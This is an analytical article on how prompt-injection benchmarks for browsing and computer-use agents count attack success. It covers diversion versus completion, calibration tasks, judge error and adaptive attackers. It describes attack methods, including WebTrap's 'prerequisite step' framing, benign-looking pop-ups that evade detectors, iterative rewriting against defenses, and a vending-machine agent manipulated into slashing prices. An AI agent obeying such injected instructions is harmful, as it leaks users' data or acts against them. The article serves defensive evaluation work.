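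The attack could have failed at several points. The agent might have upvoted the post without reading it, clicked the link but gone back after seeing the settings page, or typed the new address but never found the save button.

### Beginning an attack and completing it

Like VPI-Bench, WASP measures both how often agents begin an attack and how often they complete it. Evtimov and colleagues chose 21 attacker goals on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers store and manage code. The goals included deleting the user's project and giving the attacker access to it. The researchers combined each goal with two simple user tasks and two forms of injection, making 84 cases for each agent. The attacker could write posts, issues and comments, but couldn't change anything else.

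A GPT-4o judge read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. Separately, a program checked the final state of the site to see whether the agent had completed the attacker's goal. Another program checked the user's task. Five of the 13 setups had these results:

| Agent | Diverted from the user's task | Completed the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
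|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, page text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, page text and screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, page text as tool output | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| o1, page text as tool output | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

The robustness score for o1 would be 14% if diversion counted as failure and 83% if only completion did. Both figures are correct, but diversion measures how readily the model follows instructions on a page, while completion measures how often the attacker achieved their whole goal.

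Diversion didn't always stop the agent from completing the user's task. The attacks diverted o1 in 72 of the 84 cases, and it completed the user's task in 59. Even if those 59 include all 12 cases where it wasn't diverted, o1 was diverted and still completed the task in at least 47.

The event counted as success also affects which attacks look dangerous. Half of the injections stated the attacker's goal in plain text, and half put it in the address of a link. The link version diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 81.0% of cases, compared with 26.2% for plain text. But Claude completed the attacker's goal in 7.1% of the plain-text cases and never with the link version. Evtimov and colleagues suggest that an agent working from screenshots may not see the whole address, so it follows the link without learning what the attacker wants. The 7.1% is only 3 cases out of 42, but o1 showed the same reversal.

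Other papers don't always distinguish the two events. Wu and colleagues' AgentBait paper cites WASP's range of 16% to 86% as "attack success rates", without mentioning that it refers to diversion. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explicitly counts diversion as success, to err on the side of caution, and reports that its defense, PRUDENTIA, brought the rate on WASP to 0%. That is a much stronger result than GPT-4o-mini's 0% for completed attacks, because the attacks had diverted GPT-4o-mini more than half the time.

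In WASP, as in StakeBench, some runs may count as resistance even though the agent never read the injected instruction. One of WASP's user tasks is to comment on a GitLab issue, saying that the team is working on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the injection. The paper replaces the task with one in which the agent must choose between two comments, depending on whether the description mentions critical data loss. To choose correctly, the agent has to read the text that contains the attack.

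### Security through incompetence

Evtimov and colleagues attribute much of the gap between diversion and completion to the agents' limited abilities, and call this "security through incompetence". They labeled by hand what one GPT-4o agent did after each injection. In nearly half of the cases, its first action served the attacker. It sometimes then returned to the user's task, but often it got confused and clicked on unrelated things, even while its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal.

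Protection of this kind disappears as agents improve. If every completed attack begins with a diversion, then

completion rate = diversion rate × share of diverted runs that the agent finishes

o1 completed the attacker's goal in 14 of the 72 runs in which it was diverted, or about 19%. Suppose a later model is diverted just as often but completes the attacker's goal in 80% of those runs. Its overall completion rate would be 85.7% × 80% ≈ 69%, and its robustness score would be 31%, compared with 83% for o1, even though it would be no easier to divert.

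Some evidence suggests that ability made the difference, but it is weak. Among the setups that Evtimov and colleagues also tested on ordinary web tasks, o1's completed the most, at 21%. But GPT-4o, working from page text, completed 19% of the same tasks and finished only 1 of the 27 attacks that diverted it. The software around the models may partly explain this. GPT-4o's software showed it only the current page, so it could lose sight of the attacker's instruction when it left that page, while o1 could see up to three earlier observations.

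A later paper, *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), reduced the steps needed for WASP's attacker goals so that agents would not seem safe merely because they were unable to finish them. It tested one of WASP's own plain-text attacks against DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus on its longest GitLab tasks. The attack diverted the agent in 22 of 24 runs, and the agent completed the attacker's goal in 14 of those 22 (64%), compared with 19% for o1. The model and the user's tasks had also changed, so the easier goals may not account for all of the increase, but the result is consistent with difficulty having protected the earlier agents.

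### Checking whether the agent could have done it

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with AgentBait, proposes a way to distinguish agents that resist an attack from agents that are unable to carry out what it asks. It pairs each of its 505 attack tasks with a calibration task that needs the same interaction but contains no attack. For example, if a page tries to trick the agent into downloading a file, the user in the calibration task asks the agent to download it. An agent that can't download the file when the user asks gets no credit for not downloading it under attack.

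Each pair has one of three outcomes:

| Unsafe action in the attack task | Calibration task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Either result | Attack success |
| Not completed | Completed | Defense success |
| Not completed | Not completed | Capability failure |

Let A, D and C be the numbers of attack successes, defense successes and capability failures. The paper's three measures are then

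attack success rate = A ÷ (A + D)

defense success rate = D ÷ (A + D)

task completion rate = (A + D) ÷ (A + D + C)

Suppose an agent faces 100 attack tasks and takes the unsafe action in 20 (A). Of the other 80, it completes the calibration task in 40 (D) and fails it in 40 (C). An ordinary robustness score would count all 80 failed attacks as resistance and give 80%. With calibration, the attack success rate is 20 ÷ (20 + 40) ≈ 33%, the defense success rate is 67%, and the task completion rate is 60%.

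In the published results, calibration lowers the defense success rates of two agents by 6 to 8 points. Averaged over seven models, the open-source agent Agent-E had a task completion rate of 61.33% and a defense success rate of 79.76%, which would have been about 88% without calibration. Skyvern 2.0 had a task completion rate of 85.25% and a defense success rate of 58.01%, which would have been about 64% without calibration. Agent-E remains well ahead after calibration, so its lead doesn't come from being unable to do what attackers want.

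Calibration can still misclassify some runs. An agent that can complete an interaction only half the time may fail it under attack but succeed in the calibration task, so the tester will record a defense. A cautious agent might refuse to enter a credit card number even when the user asks, so the tester will record that it was unable to. An agent that never notices the injection also counts as having defended itself if it passes the calibration task.

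An agent's lack of ability can also help an attacker. In one task, a user asked Skyvern 1.0 to complete a job application that ended with a field for a credit card number. The agent at first refused to fill in the field. But it didn't recognize that it had submitted the form, so it started over several times. On later attempts it dismissed the field as irrelevant, then decided that the number was necessary and entered it.

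### Changing the software around the model

Wu, Chen and colleagues use "harness" to mean the software around the model, which interprets the user's request, converts the page into something the model can read, organizes planning and carries out the clicks. They tested six harness configurations with each of seven models. With GPT-4o, the defense success rate was 83.79% in Agent-E and 42.89% in Skyvern 2.0. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average of the seven models, 77.10%, but in Agent-E it scored 75.19%, below GPT-4o.

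These figures combine prompt injection with deceptive page design, such as fake pop-ups, and with harmful requests from the user. The separate results show that the harness and the model matter for different reasons. Each range in the table runs from the lowest average attack success rate to the highest:

| Attack | Across the six harnesses | Across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 8.0% to 49.4% | 27.8% to 37.6% |
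| Deceptive page design | 23.0% to 54.4% | 22.6% to 46.6% |
| Harmful user request | 8.5% to 43.5% | 3.3% to 57.9% |

For harmful requests, the choice of model mattered more than the harness, as expected if refusal comes mainly from the model's training. For prompt injection, results differed by 41 points between harnesses but only 10 between models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 complied with few harmful requests but followed more than a third of injections. A developer who tests a model in one harness and sells it in another could therefore publish a prompt injection score that doesn't reflect how the product behaves.

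The researchers also tested two commercial agents as their makers supply them. Prompt injection succeeded 16.67% of the time against Claude Computer Use with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 14.29% of the time against Gemini Computer Use with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Only Skyvern 1.0 had a lower attack success rate.

Changing one part of a harness altered the results. The researchers used GPT-4o and a sample of 100 attacks from web pages, and measured the share of attacks reaching the planning stage that each harness stopped there. Skyvern 1.0 stopped 70.73%, but only 54.05% after the researchers removed an instruction to keep to the user's goal. Agent-E's planner stopped 19.35% when it worked from a plan written by an earlier model call and did not have the user's original request. An instruction from a page could enter that plan and then pass for a legitimate step. When the researchers added the original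 request, the planner stopped 43.59%.

Some of the attack pages contained no injected instruction. For example, a form for choosing courses included a field for a credit card number. SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50.00% of such cases within the prompt injection set, and in 49.37% of the cases with injected text. For this harness, the injected text apparently added nothing, so it would be wrong to attribute all the successes to it. Running each page with and without the injection, similar to StakeBench's attack-free baseline, shows how much of the unsafe behavior the attack caused. Users also need protection from unsafe actions that happen without an injection, because the agent still sends their card number to the same place.

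### When the user and the attacker both succeed

Testers use two measures to find out whether an agent still does its job:

benign utility = user tasks completed with no attack present ÷ user tasks attempted

utility under attack = user tasks completed with an attack present ÷ user tasks attempted

High utility under attack doesn't show that the attacks failed, because an agent can complete the user's task and the attacker's as well. Liu and colleagues designed WebTrap to produce this outcome. The attack presents the attacker's goal as a step that the agent must finish before it can continue, then sends the agent back to the user's task. In a typical test, the user wants a fact from deep inside a travel website, and the attacker wants the agent to visit a simplified GitLab on the way and create an access token there.

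The researchers classified 126 runs on long web tasks by whether each side got what it wanted. The table compares WebTrap with Combined Attack, an older method that tries to override the user's instructions with a fixed template. The counts follow from the published percentages:

| Outcome | WebTrap | Combined Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both goals completed | 60 | 11 |
| Only the attacker's goal | 12 | 10 |
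| Only the user's goal | 42 | 48 |
| Neither goal | 12 | 57 |
| Attack success rate | 57% | 17% |
| Utility under attack | 81% | 47% |

The more successful attack also did less damage to the user's task. With WebTrap, the user got a correct answer in 102 runs, and the attacker also succeeded in 60 of those. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed those 60 attacks. A person watching the browser might have noticed, since an agent looking up hotel details has no reason to open GitLab.

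Combined Attack shows the opposite problem. In 57 runs, the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. A robustness score would count these runs as resisted attacks. But the agent completed about 95% of these user tasks when there was no attack, so the attack did a lot of harm without achieving the attacker's goal.

Testers can only tell how often an agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's goal if they record both results for each run. Liu and colleagues also report scores that count a goal as completed if the agent achieves it in any of three runs. By this measure, the attack success rate and the utility under attack were both 91.67% on the long GitLab tasks. These scores don't show how often the agent completed both goals in the same run, because the successes may come from different runs.

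### An agent that ignores the page

Evtimov and colleagues note that an agent can achieve perfect security by stopping as soon as it receives a request. It never obeys an attacker, so its robustness score is 100%, but it also does nothing for the user. Calibration handles this case fairly well. The agent fails every calibration task, so A and D are both zero, and the attack and defense success rates are 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

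An agent that follows the user but ignores every instruction on a page is harder to detect. It passes the calibration task because it downloads a file when the user asks directly. It ignores the injection on the attack page, so its defense success rate is 100%. But it couldn't buy a kettle, because it would also ignore the instructions at checkout. Only a benign utility test that includes tasks whose steps appear on the page would reveal this failure.

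Actual systems come close to this. In WASP, GPT-4o-mini completed the attacker's goal in 0% of its runs, which by that measure would make it the most robust agent in the table, but in 59 of its 84 runs it completed neither the attacker's goal nor the user's task.

Defenses can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues tested two filters that divide the agent's input into segments and delete any that look like an injection. In 20 file-search tasks, with three tries at each, the undefended agent completed the attacker's goal 55% of the time and the user's goal 60% of the time. With either filter, both figures fell to 0%. The stricter filter worked much better on the long GitLab tasks, where it cut the attack success rate from 91.67% to 4.17% but lowered utility under attack only from 91.67% to 79.17%. All of these runs included an attack, so they don't show how the filters would affect clean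 material.

### Grading by logs and grading by language model

Wu, Chen and colleagues added code to their test pages that records clicks on certain buttons, text submitted in forms, and attempts to download files or grant permissions. A program then applies fixed rules to these records to decide whether each attack worked. Because the evidence comes from the page, the method works on any agent, including commercial ones that don't reveal their internal steps.

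A rule detects only the behavior its designer anticipated. The form rule compares what the agent submitted with expected values, so an agent that obeyed the attacker but mistyped the card number could be counted as safe. A stray click on a monitored download button would count as a successful attack, regardless of the agent's intent. On live websites, rules also stop working when the pages change, and *WebRetriever* (2026) notes that they need constant maintenance.

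A language model can grade what is hard to put into rules, such as whether a text is abusive or whether an agent has begun to pursue a different goal. Wu, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the tasks in which users asked for harmful text. It agreed with the human graders on all but about three of 672 outputs (99.55%). This grading was fairly easy because GPT-4o had one piece of text to judge and specific criteria. GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers less often on StakeBench, where it had to judge full runs.

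A model judge's accuracy also depends on what it sees. According to *WebRetriever*, early judges looked only at the final screenshot and missed what had happened before it. Such a judge could easily pass a WebTrap run, because the agent ends on the page the user wanted. Giving the judge the whole run uses many more tokens, and *WebRetriever* reports that hallucination still limits how well some judges agree with people.

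Judging every step also risks counting clean runs as diverted. WebTrap's judge examines each step and counts the whole run as diverted if it flags any one of them. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of innocent steps, and the errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of clean 20-step runs. WebTrap's judge must have been much more accurate than that, because it flagged none of the 24 runs under several of the weaker attacks.

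When a benchmark measures diversion and completion with different methods, part of the gap between the two rates may come from the graders. WASP does this, and so does *RedTeamCUA* (2025), which uses one evaluator for attempted attacks and another for successful ones. If WASP's judge had mistaken hesitation for diversion, incompetence would explain less of the gap. The hand-labeled sample suggests that the judge didn't often make this mistake. In that sample, GPT-4o took a first step for the attacker in nearly half of the cases, close to the 42.9% diversion rate that the judge reported for the same setup.

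Grading errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. Let p be the true attack success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

measured rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

A judge might flag 98% of successful attacks (s = 98%) and 2% of failed ones (f = 2%). If half of all attacks succeed, the measured success rate is 50%, which is correct. If only 1% succeed, the measured rate is about 3%, and two-thirds of the recorded successes are errors. The agent's published robustness score would then be 97%, when its true robustness is 99%. To support a score of 99%, a developer needs a judge that is wrong far less than 1% of the time, or people who check every run the judge flags and a good sample of the rest.

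## Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many tests use a fixed attack set, which testers write or collect in advance and run unchanged against every model. Even with perfect grading, the score measures only how well an agent resists those particular attacks. It doesn't show what would happen if an attacker saw one fail and rewrote it.

Suppose a review on the kettle page contains an instruction to send the buyer's home address to a stranger, and the agent ignores it. In a fixed test, the tester records a resisted attack and moves on to the next case. A real attacker would notice that no address had arrived, and might replace the review with a fake delivery calculator with a field for the same address.

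Fixed sets are still useful for comparing models and for catching old weaknesses that return. But the attacks people use keep changing. For BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues dated 30,552 distinct injections that a deployed browser agent had met on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They sorted the injections by type, position on the page and attacker's goal. By the end of 2025, 481 combinations of the three had appeared, and another 133 appeared over the next nine months. A test set fixed at the end of 2025 would have missed more than a fifth of the 614 combinations known by late September 2026.

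### What the attacker knows, tries and sees

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to how the tested model or defense behaves. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. People wrote some of the attacks by hand. Others came from random search, which tries many changes and keeps the ones that help, from reinforcement learning, which trains an attacker on its own successes, or from calculations that use the target model's parameters. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites this work as evidence that defenses can look robust against fixed attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows how they work.

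The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the agent. An attacker who knows that a detector looks for commands can avoid writing anything that looks like one. An attacker with 64 tries will usually find more successful attacks than an attacker with 10. An attacker who can read everything the agent did will learn more from a failure than one who sees only that the attack failed.

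Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, measured how much feedback helps an attacker. They had a language model write messages to make another model break a higher-ranking instruction, using the IH-Challenge tasks. The attacker either made each attempt independently or saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. More attempts helped in both conditions. For the same number of attempts, the attacker succeeded more often when it could see the results, and the advantage was clearest when it had many attempts.

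Three recent tests give the attacker different resources. AdaptiveVPI, from *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses*, tests defenses against deceptive pop-ups. BrowseSafe-Adapt, part of BrowseSafe++, rewrites injections found on real websites. GPT-Red is OpenAI's automated attacker.

| Test | What the attacker knows | Number of tries | What it sees after a failure | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
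| AdaptiveVPI | The site, the user's task and how the defense works | Up to 10 | The defense's explanation, or the agent's responses and actions | The pop-up's text and the page background |
| BrowseSafe-Adapt | The page, the user's task and the attack goal | Up to 64 | A critique of the agent's run and the parts of the goal it didn't meet | The injection's wording, format and position |
| GPT-Red | Usually the user's latest message and the content it will alter | A limited number | Sometimes the whole run, and often the probability of each token | One tool result or a few files |

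A higher attack success rate in one of these tests than in another therefore doesn't mean that the agents were weaker.

### Pop-ups that look ordinary

The pop-ups in VPI-Bench openly display the malicious task, while those in AdaptiveVPI show an ordinary notice with a single button whose destination address appears only in the page's code. The notice may be a human-verification check, a sign-in prompt, or a request to allow notifications or add a browser extension. Clicking the button starts a download or opens either a sign-in form or a page that requests a permission.

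The researchers wrote two notices of each kind, six in all, and paired each with all three outcomes on copies of ten websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and the BBC. This gave 10 × 6 × 3 = 180 pages. They prepared one set for computer-use agents, which work from screenshots alone, and another for browser-use agents, for a total of 360 pages. On each site, the user's task was simple, such as finding the lowest price for a 55-inch television.

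AdaptiveVPI records how far each attack gets:

| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Diversion | Reaches the attacker's page |
| Engagement | Clicks, types or otherwise interacts there |
| Compromise | Requests the file, types into the sign-in form or grants the permission |

A program determines all three from page addresses, the agent's actions and the site's logs, so the results don't depend on a model judge. The compromise measure slightly favors the attacker, because typing anything into the sign-in form counts, even if it isn't a real password. Downloads have no page for the agent to reach, so they count only toward compromise.

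Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Without a defense, the fixed pop-ups compromised the browser-use agent in 89.3% of 540 runs and the computer-use agent in 92.0%. The researchers tested 11 defenses on the browser-use agent and 10 on the computer-use agent. Some defenses were detectors that inspected the page, one checked each proposed action against the user's task, and the rest added warnings or examples to the agent's prompt.

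The table gives compromise rates for the browser-use agent with some of these defenses. WARD-2B and SnapGuard are detectors, and DeAction checks actions.

| Defense | Explicit VPI-Bench pop-ups | Ordinary-looking pop-ups, fixed | Ordinary-looking pop-ups, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | Not given |
| Warning from VPI-Bench | 35.1% | 89.4% | 96.7% |
| WARD-2B | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
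| DeAction | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| SnapGuard | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |

WARD-2B, DeAction and SnapGuard stopped every explicit attack. The undefended agent attempted 98.8% of these attacks but completed only 35.1%, because it often couldn't finish the ones with several steps. Anyone who tested only with VPI-Bench would have concluded that all three defenses worked perfectly on this agent.

WARD-2B then failed almost completely against pop-ups that looked like routine notices, even before the attacker adapted. Such pop-ups also got past most of the other defenses. The high compromise rates show that these defenses depended on an attack looking malicious, which is a different weakness from being vulnerable to an attacker who adapts over several rounds.

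Adapting the attack mattered most against the few defenses that had worked. For each page and defense, another copy of Qwen3-VL-8B received a description of the defense and rewrote the pop-up for up to ten rounds, counting the original page as one round. It had to keep the same kind of notice and could not change the button's destination. The researchers then ran the selected page three more times so that one lucky success during the search wouldn't determine the result.

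Against an adaptive attacker, the compromise rate for the browser-use agent with SnapGuard rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. SnapGuard's earlier success was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the screenshot's visual complexity, and the plain borders in browser-use screenshots pushed most pages below the threshold, which set off the alarm. SnapGuard was reacting more to the page's appearance than to the request in the pop-up, and the adaptive attacker could change the page's background.

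When attackers adapted, the computer-use agent's compromise rate rose from 24.3% to 78.3% with SnapGuard, from 60.9% to 88.3% with DeAction, and from 36.9% to 69.8% with In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples of careful reasoning about suspicious pages. For every other defense on either agent, the rate rose by at most 7.3 percentage points.

Averaged across all defenses, the adapted attacks compromised the browser-use agent 91.99% of the time and the computer-use agent 91.87%. The fixed pop-ups already averaged about 81% and 78%, so adaptation added only about 11 and 14 points. SnapGuard alone accounts for more than half of the increase on the browser-use agent.

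The intermediate levels help show where the defenses worked. Without a defense, the computer-use agent completed the sign-in or permission attack every time it reached the attacker's page. With SnapGuard, it reached that page in 76.7% of runs with fixed pop-ups but never interacted with it, because the detector raised an alarm there first. The adapted pages raised engagement from 0% to 83.3%. The undefended browser-use agent reached the attacker's page every time but stopped without interacting in 15.3% of runs, so a tester shouldn't credit a defense for those failed attacks.

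Defenses still gave some protection against adapted attacks when the attack required an action the defense was designed to question. DeAction often blocked the agent from granting permissions, and attacks that sought permissions compromised the browser-use agent only 43.3% of the time. In-Context Defense, whose examples showed the agent refusing to enter passwords, limited sign-in attacks on the computer-use agent to a 46.7% success rate.

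AdaptiveVPI optimized every attack on one small model, against which about nine in ten of the pop-ups succeeded even before adaptation. It also tested adapted pages that had worked against Qwen3-VL-8B on two other open models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. With defenses in place, these pages compromised browser-use agents 84.1% of the time on Gemma and 94.7% on Muse-Glimmer, and computer-use agents 92.2% and 83.9% of the time, respectively. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it on another. But these pages were chosen because they had already succeeded, and AdaptiveVPI tested no frontier model. A stronger model might dismiss the original pop-ups far more often, which would also leave more room for adaptation to raise the success rate.

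### A detector trained on the attacks

The researchers also tried to repair WARD-2B by training it further on AdaptiveVPI's attack pages. Compromise fell to 0% on both agents. They then replaced the pop-ups' text with legitimate notices and removed the malicious destinations, and the new detector still flagged a large share of the pages:

| Measure | Original WARD-2B | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
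| Compromise, computer-use agent | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Compromise, browser-use agent | 87.0% | 0.0% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, computer-use agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms on harmless pop-ups, browser-use agent | 1.1% | 76.7% |

The detector seems to have learned largely to flag pop-ups in general. On the browser-use agent, it would interrupt the user at about three of every four harmless pop-ups. It also flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups based on VPI-Bench, while the original detector had flagged none of them.

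The 0% was also measured against fixed attacks. The paper compares it with the original detector's results on the unadapted pages, and reports no new search for pop-ups that could get past the retrained version. An attacker with ten more rounds might find some. That might be difficult because the detector flags almost any pop-up, but an attacker could also stop using pop-ups.

False alarms also weaken the case for DeAction. On pages that were either clean or had an ordinary cookie banner, it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the browser-use agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. With the browser-use agent, it therefore interrupted most runs on harmless pages while lowering the compromise rate only modestly, to 70.4%.

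### Rewriting injections from real websites

BrowseSafe-Adapt, which tests stronger models, starts with an injection from BrowseSafe++ and runs the agent in a sandbox with made-up files, messages and private data. Chen and colleagues define what counts as a successful attack before the run. If the attack fails, one language model reviews the run to work out why, and another rewrites the injection. The software records earlier attempts by strategy, so the search can return to a promising approach when the latest one stalls.

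The researchers ran 1,024 tasks against agents on seven models. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 64 attempts worked:

| Agent's model | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
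| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

With the original injections, every model has a robustness score of at least 96%. Kimi K2 scores 99.4%, slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5, but once the attacks are adapted, it is the weakest of the seven models and Sonnet 5 is by far the strongest. This change was hard to predict from the fixed test, partly because so few of the original attacks succeeded. They worked on 5 tasks (0.49%) for GPT-5.5 and 21 (2.05%) for Sonnet 5.

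The increases reflect both rewriting the injection and trying again, since even an unchanged injection might work on a later attempt. Repetition can't explain most of the increase. If each attempt with GPT-5.5's original injections had the same average success rate of 0.49%, 64 independent attempts would succeed on at most about 27% of tasks, far below 65.23%. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attacks succeeded on 78.91% of tasks within eight attempts, while repetition alone would give at most about 28%.

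Both columns of the table are useful to someone deciding whether to trust an agent. The original injections are closer to what an agent encounters on the web today, although the researchers found most of them with a detector and a list of textual cues, which may have missed the better-disguised ones. The adapted column shows how an agent fares against an attacker willing to work on that particular agent. Such an attacker can make many attempts without inside access, since anyone can build a page, send a commercially available agent to it and watch what happens. They would usually see less of the agent's run than BrowseSafe-Adapt does, so they might need more attempts.

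A detector slowed this search but didn't stop it. The researchers put BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector trained on BrowseSafe++, in front of the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page was blocked.

| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
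| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| User tasks completed with no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector protected best against an attacker with few attempts. It blocked 94.53% of the original attack pages, which would look like strong protection in a fixed test, but an attacker who could try more versions needed only one that it missed. Of the 862 eventual successes, 848 were on pages that the detector had passed. The detector also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by about 7 percentage points.

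### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Developers can also use an automated attacker to improve a model before release. OpenAI trains its attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play, in which GPT-Red and the models it attacks (the defenders) learn at the same time. As Wallace and colleagues describe it, each round begins with a user task and a point where outside content, such as a search result, enters the task. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. It drafts an attack, tests it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.

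Programs and language models then check that the attack stays within the rules. For example, GPT-Red might control the text of one search result, but it can't alter how the search tool works. An attack that breaks the rules earns no reward. If the attack is valid, the software inserts it and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Requiring the defender to finish the task keeps it from resisting attacks by doing nothing.

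GPT-Red trains against several defenders, so it can't rely on the quirks of one. As the defenders improve, it has to find new attacks, and the defenders then train on these harder examples. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest reinforcement learning runs.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) compares an attack model of the same name with human red-teamers. The model found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from a public competition, which it had not trained on, while the humans did so in 13%. Part of this advantage probably comes from testing drafts. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could query the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did in either setup.

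GPT-Red also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red first practiced on a simulation, where it could see which tools the agent used, then attacked the live agent. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered an item worth more than $100 and offered it for 50 cents, and canceled another customer's order. This agent wasn't a browsing agent, but the case shows that an attacker can do the trial and error on a copy and make only a few attempts on the real target.

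### What 96.23% and 99.79% count

OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its production models, starting with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ). It trained GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red itself, then used GPT-Red again to measure that model's robustness. The results cover direct attacks, in which the user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or an application's developer, and indirect attacks, in which a third party puts an instruction in a tool's output. Indirect attacks are the kind that matters for a browsing agent.

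GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the direct attacks. TechRepublic gives its failure rate on indirect attacks as 3.77%, about 75 times as high. The two smaller models failed slightly less often on indirect attacks, at 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In September, OpenAI reported that robustness to indirect attacks had risen from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. The lower score is Sol's, since it corresponds to a 3.77% failure rate. Astra therefore failed on 0.21% of indirect attacks, about one-eighteenth of Sol's rate.

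In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI defines these attack success rates as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of times GPT-Red queried the defender. They don't measure the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually found a successful attack.

Suppose GPT-Red made 25 queries in each of 20 scenarios, and 19 of the 500 queries succeeded. The attack success rate would be 3.8%, close to Sol's. But GPT-Red would have succeeded in 95% of the scenarios if each success came from a different one, and in only 5% if they all came from the same one. The average over queries also includes early drafts that GPT-Red used to probe the model, so its final attack could be much more effective than the average suggests. Sol's 3.77% is an average over queries, so it can't be compared with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1.

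An adaptive attacker doesn't always produce a lower score than fixed attacks do. Sol withstood 96.23% of GPT-Red's attacks and 91.0% of the fixed attacks in the Search and Function-Calling set. However, the two tests used different scenarios, GPT-Red's average included weak drafts that would raise the score, and Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

Because OpenAI trains and tests with the same attacker, its models may resist GPT-Red better than they resist other attackers. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red's predecessors discovered a technique that imitates the target model's own reasoning, and it worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol. This is progress against a known technique, but it doesn't show how well Sol would resist an attacker that uses different techniques.

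OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with attackers that revise their approach over a conversation. These attackers had supplied no training data and were quite different from those used in training, but Astra still did better than earlier models. OpenAI doesn't report a prompt injection test with adaptive attackers held out of training, so the best available check comes from outside the company.

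### Gray Swan's test of Astra

Gray Swan tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,810 attacks selected from the public competitions it ran in early 2026. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use. Averaged over the harmful behaviors tested, the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

The 8.5% is about 40 times Astra's failure rate against GPT-Red, but much of that gap could come from how the two tests count failures. OpenAI's 0.21% is an average over single queries, while Gray Swan gives the attacker 15 attempts and counts a failure if any of them succeeds. Likewise, another company's figure can't be compared with Astra's 8.5% unless it also allows 15 attempts on the same attacks.

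Astra's failure rate was 94% lower than Sol's against GPT-Red and 69% lower in Gray Swan's test. The smaller improvement on outside attacks may mean that Astra became especially good at resisting the attacker it trained with, but it could also result from the tests measuring failures in different units. OpenAI ran Gray Swan's test on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and doesn't say whether Sol had them too, so some of the improvement in that test may have come from the safeguards.

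Gray Swan's attacks were originally adaptive, because competitors could revise whatever failed against the models of the time, but Astra faced them as a fixed set. The latest came from April 2026, five months before Astra's release, so nobody had revised them in response to Astra's behavior. The 8.5% figure usefully measures how Astra handles strong attacks designed for other models, but it is probably too low for attackers who can test and revise their attacks against Astra. Measuring the rate for such attackers would take a new competition in which participants could attack Astra, see how it responded and try again.

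## From a rate per attempt to the chance of compromise

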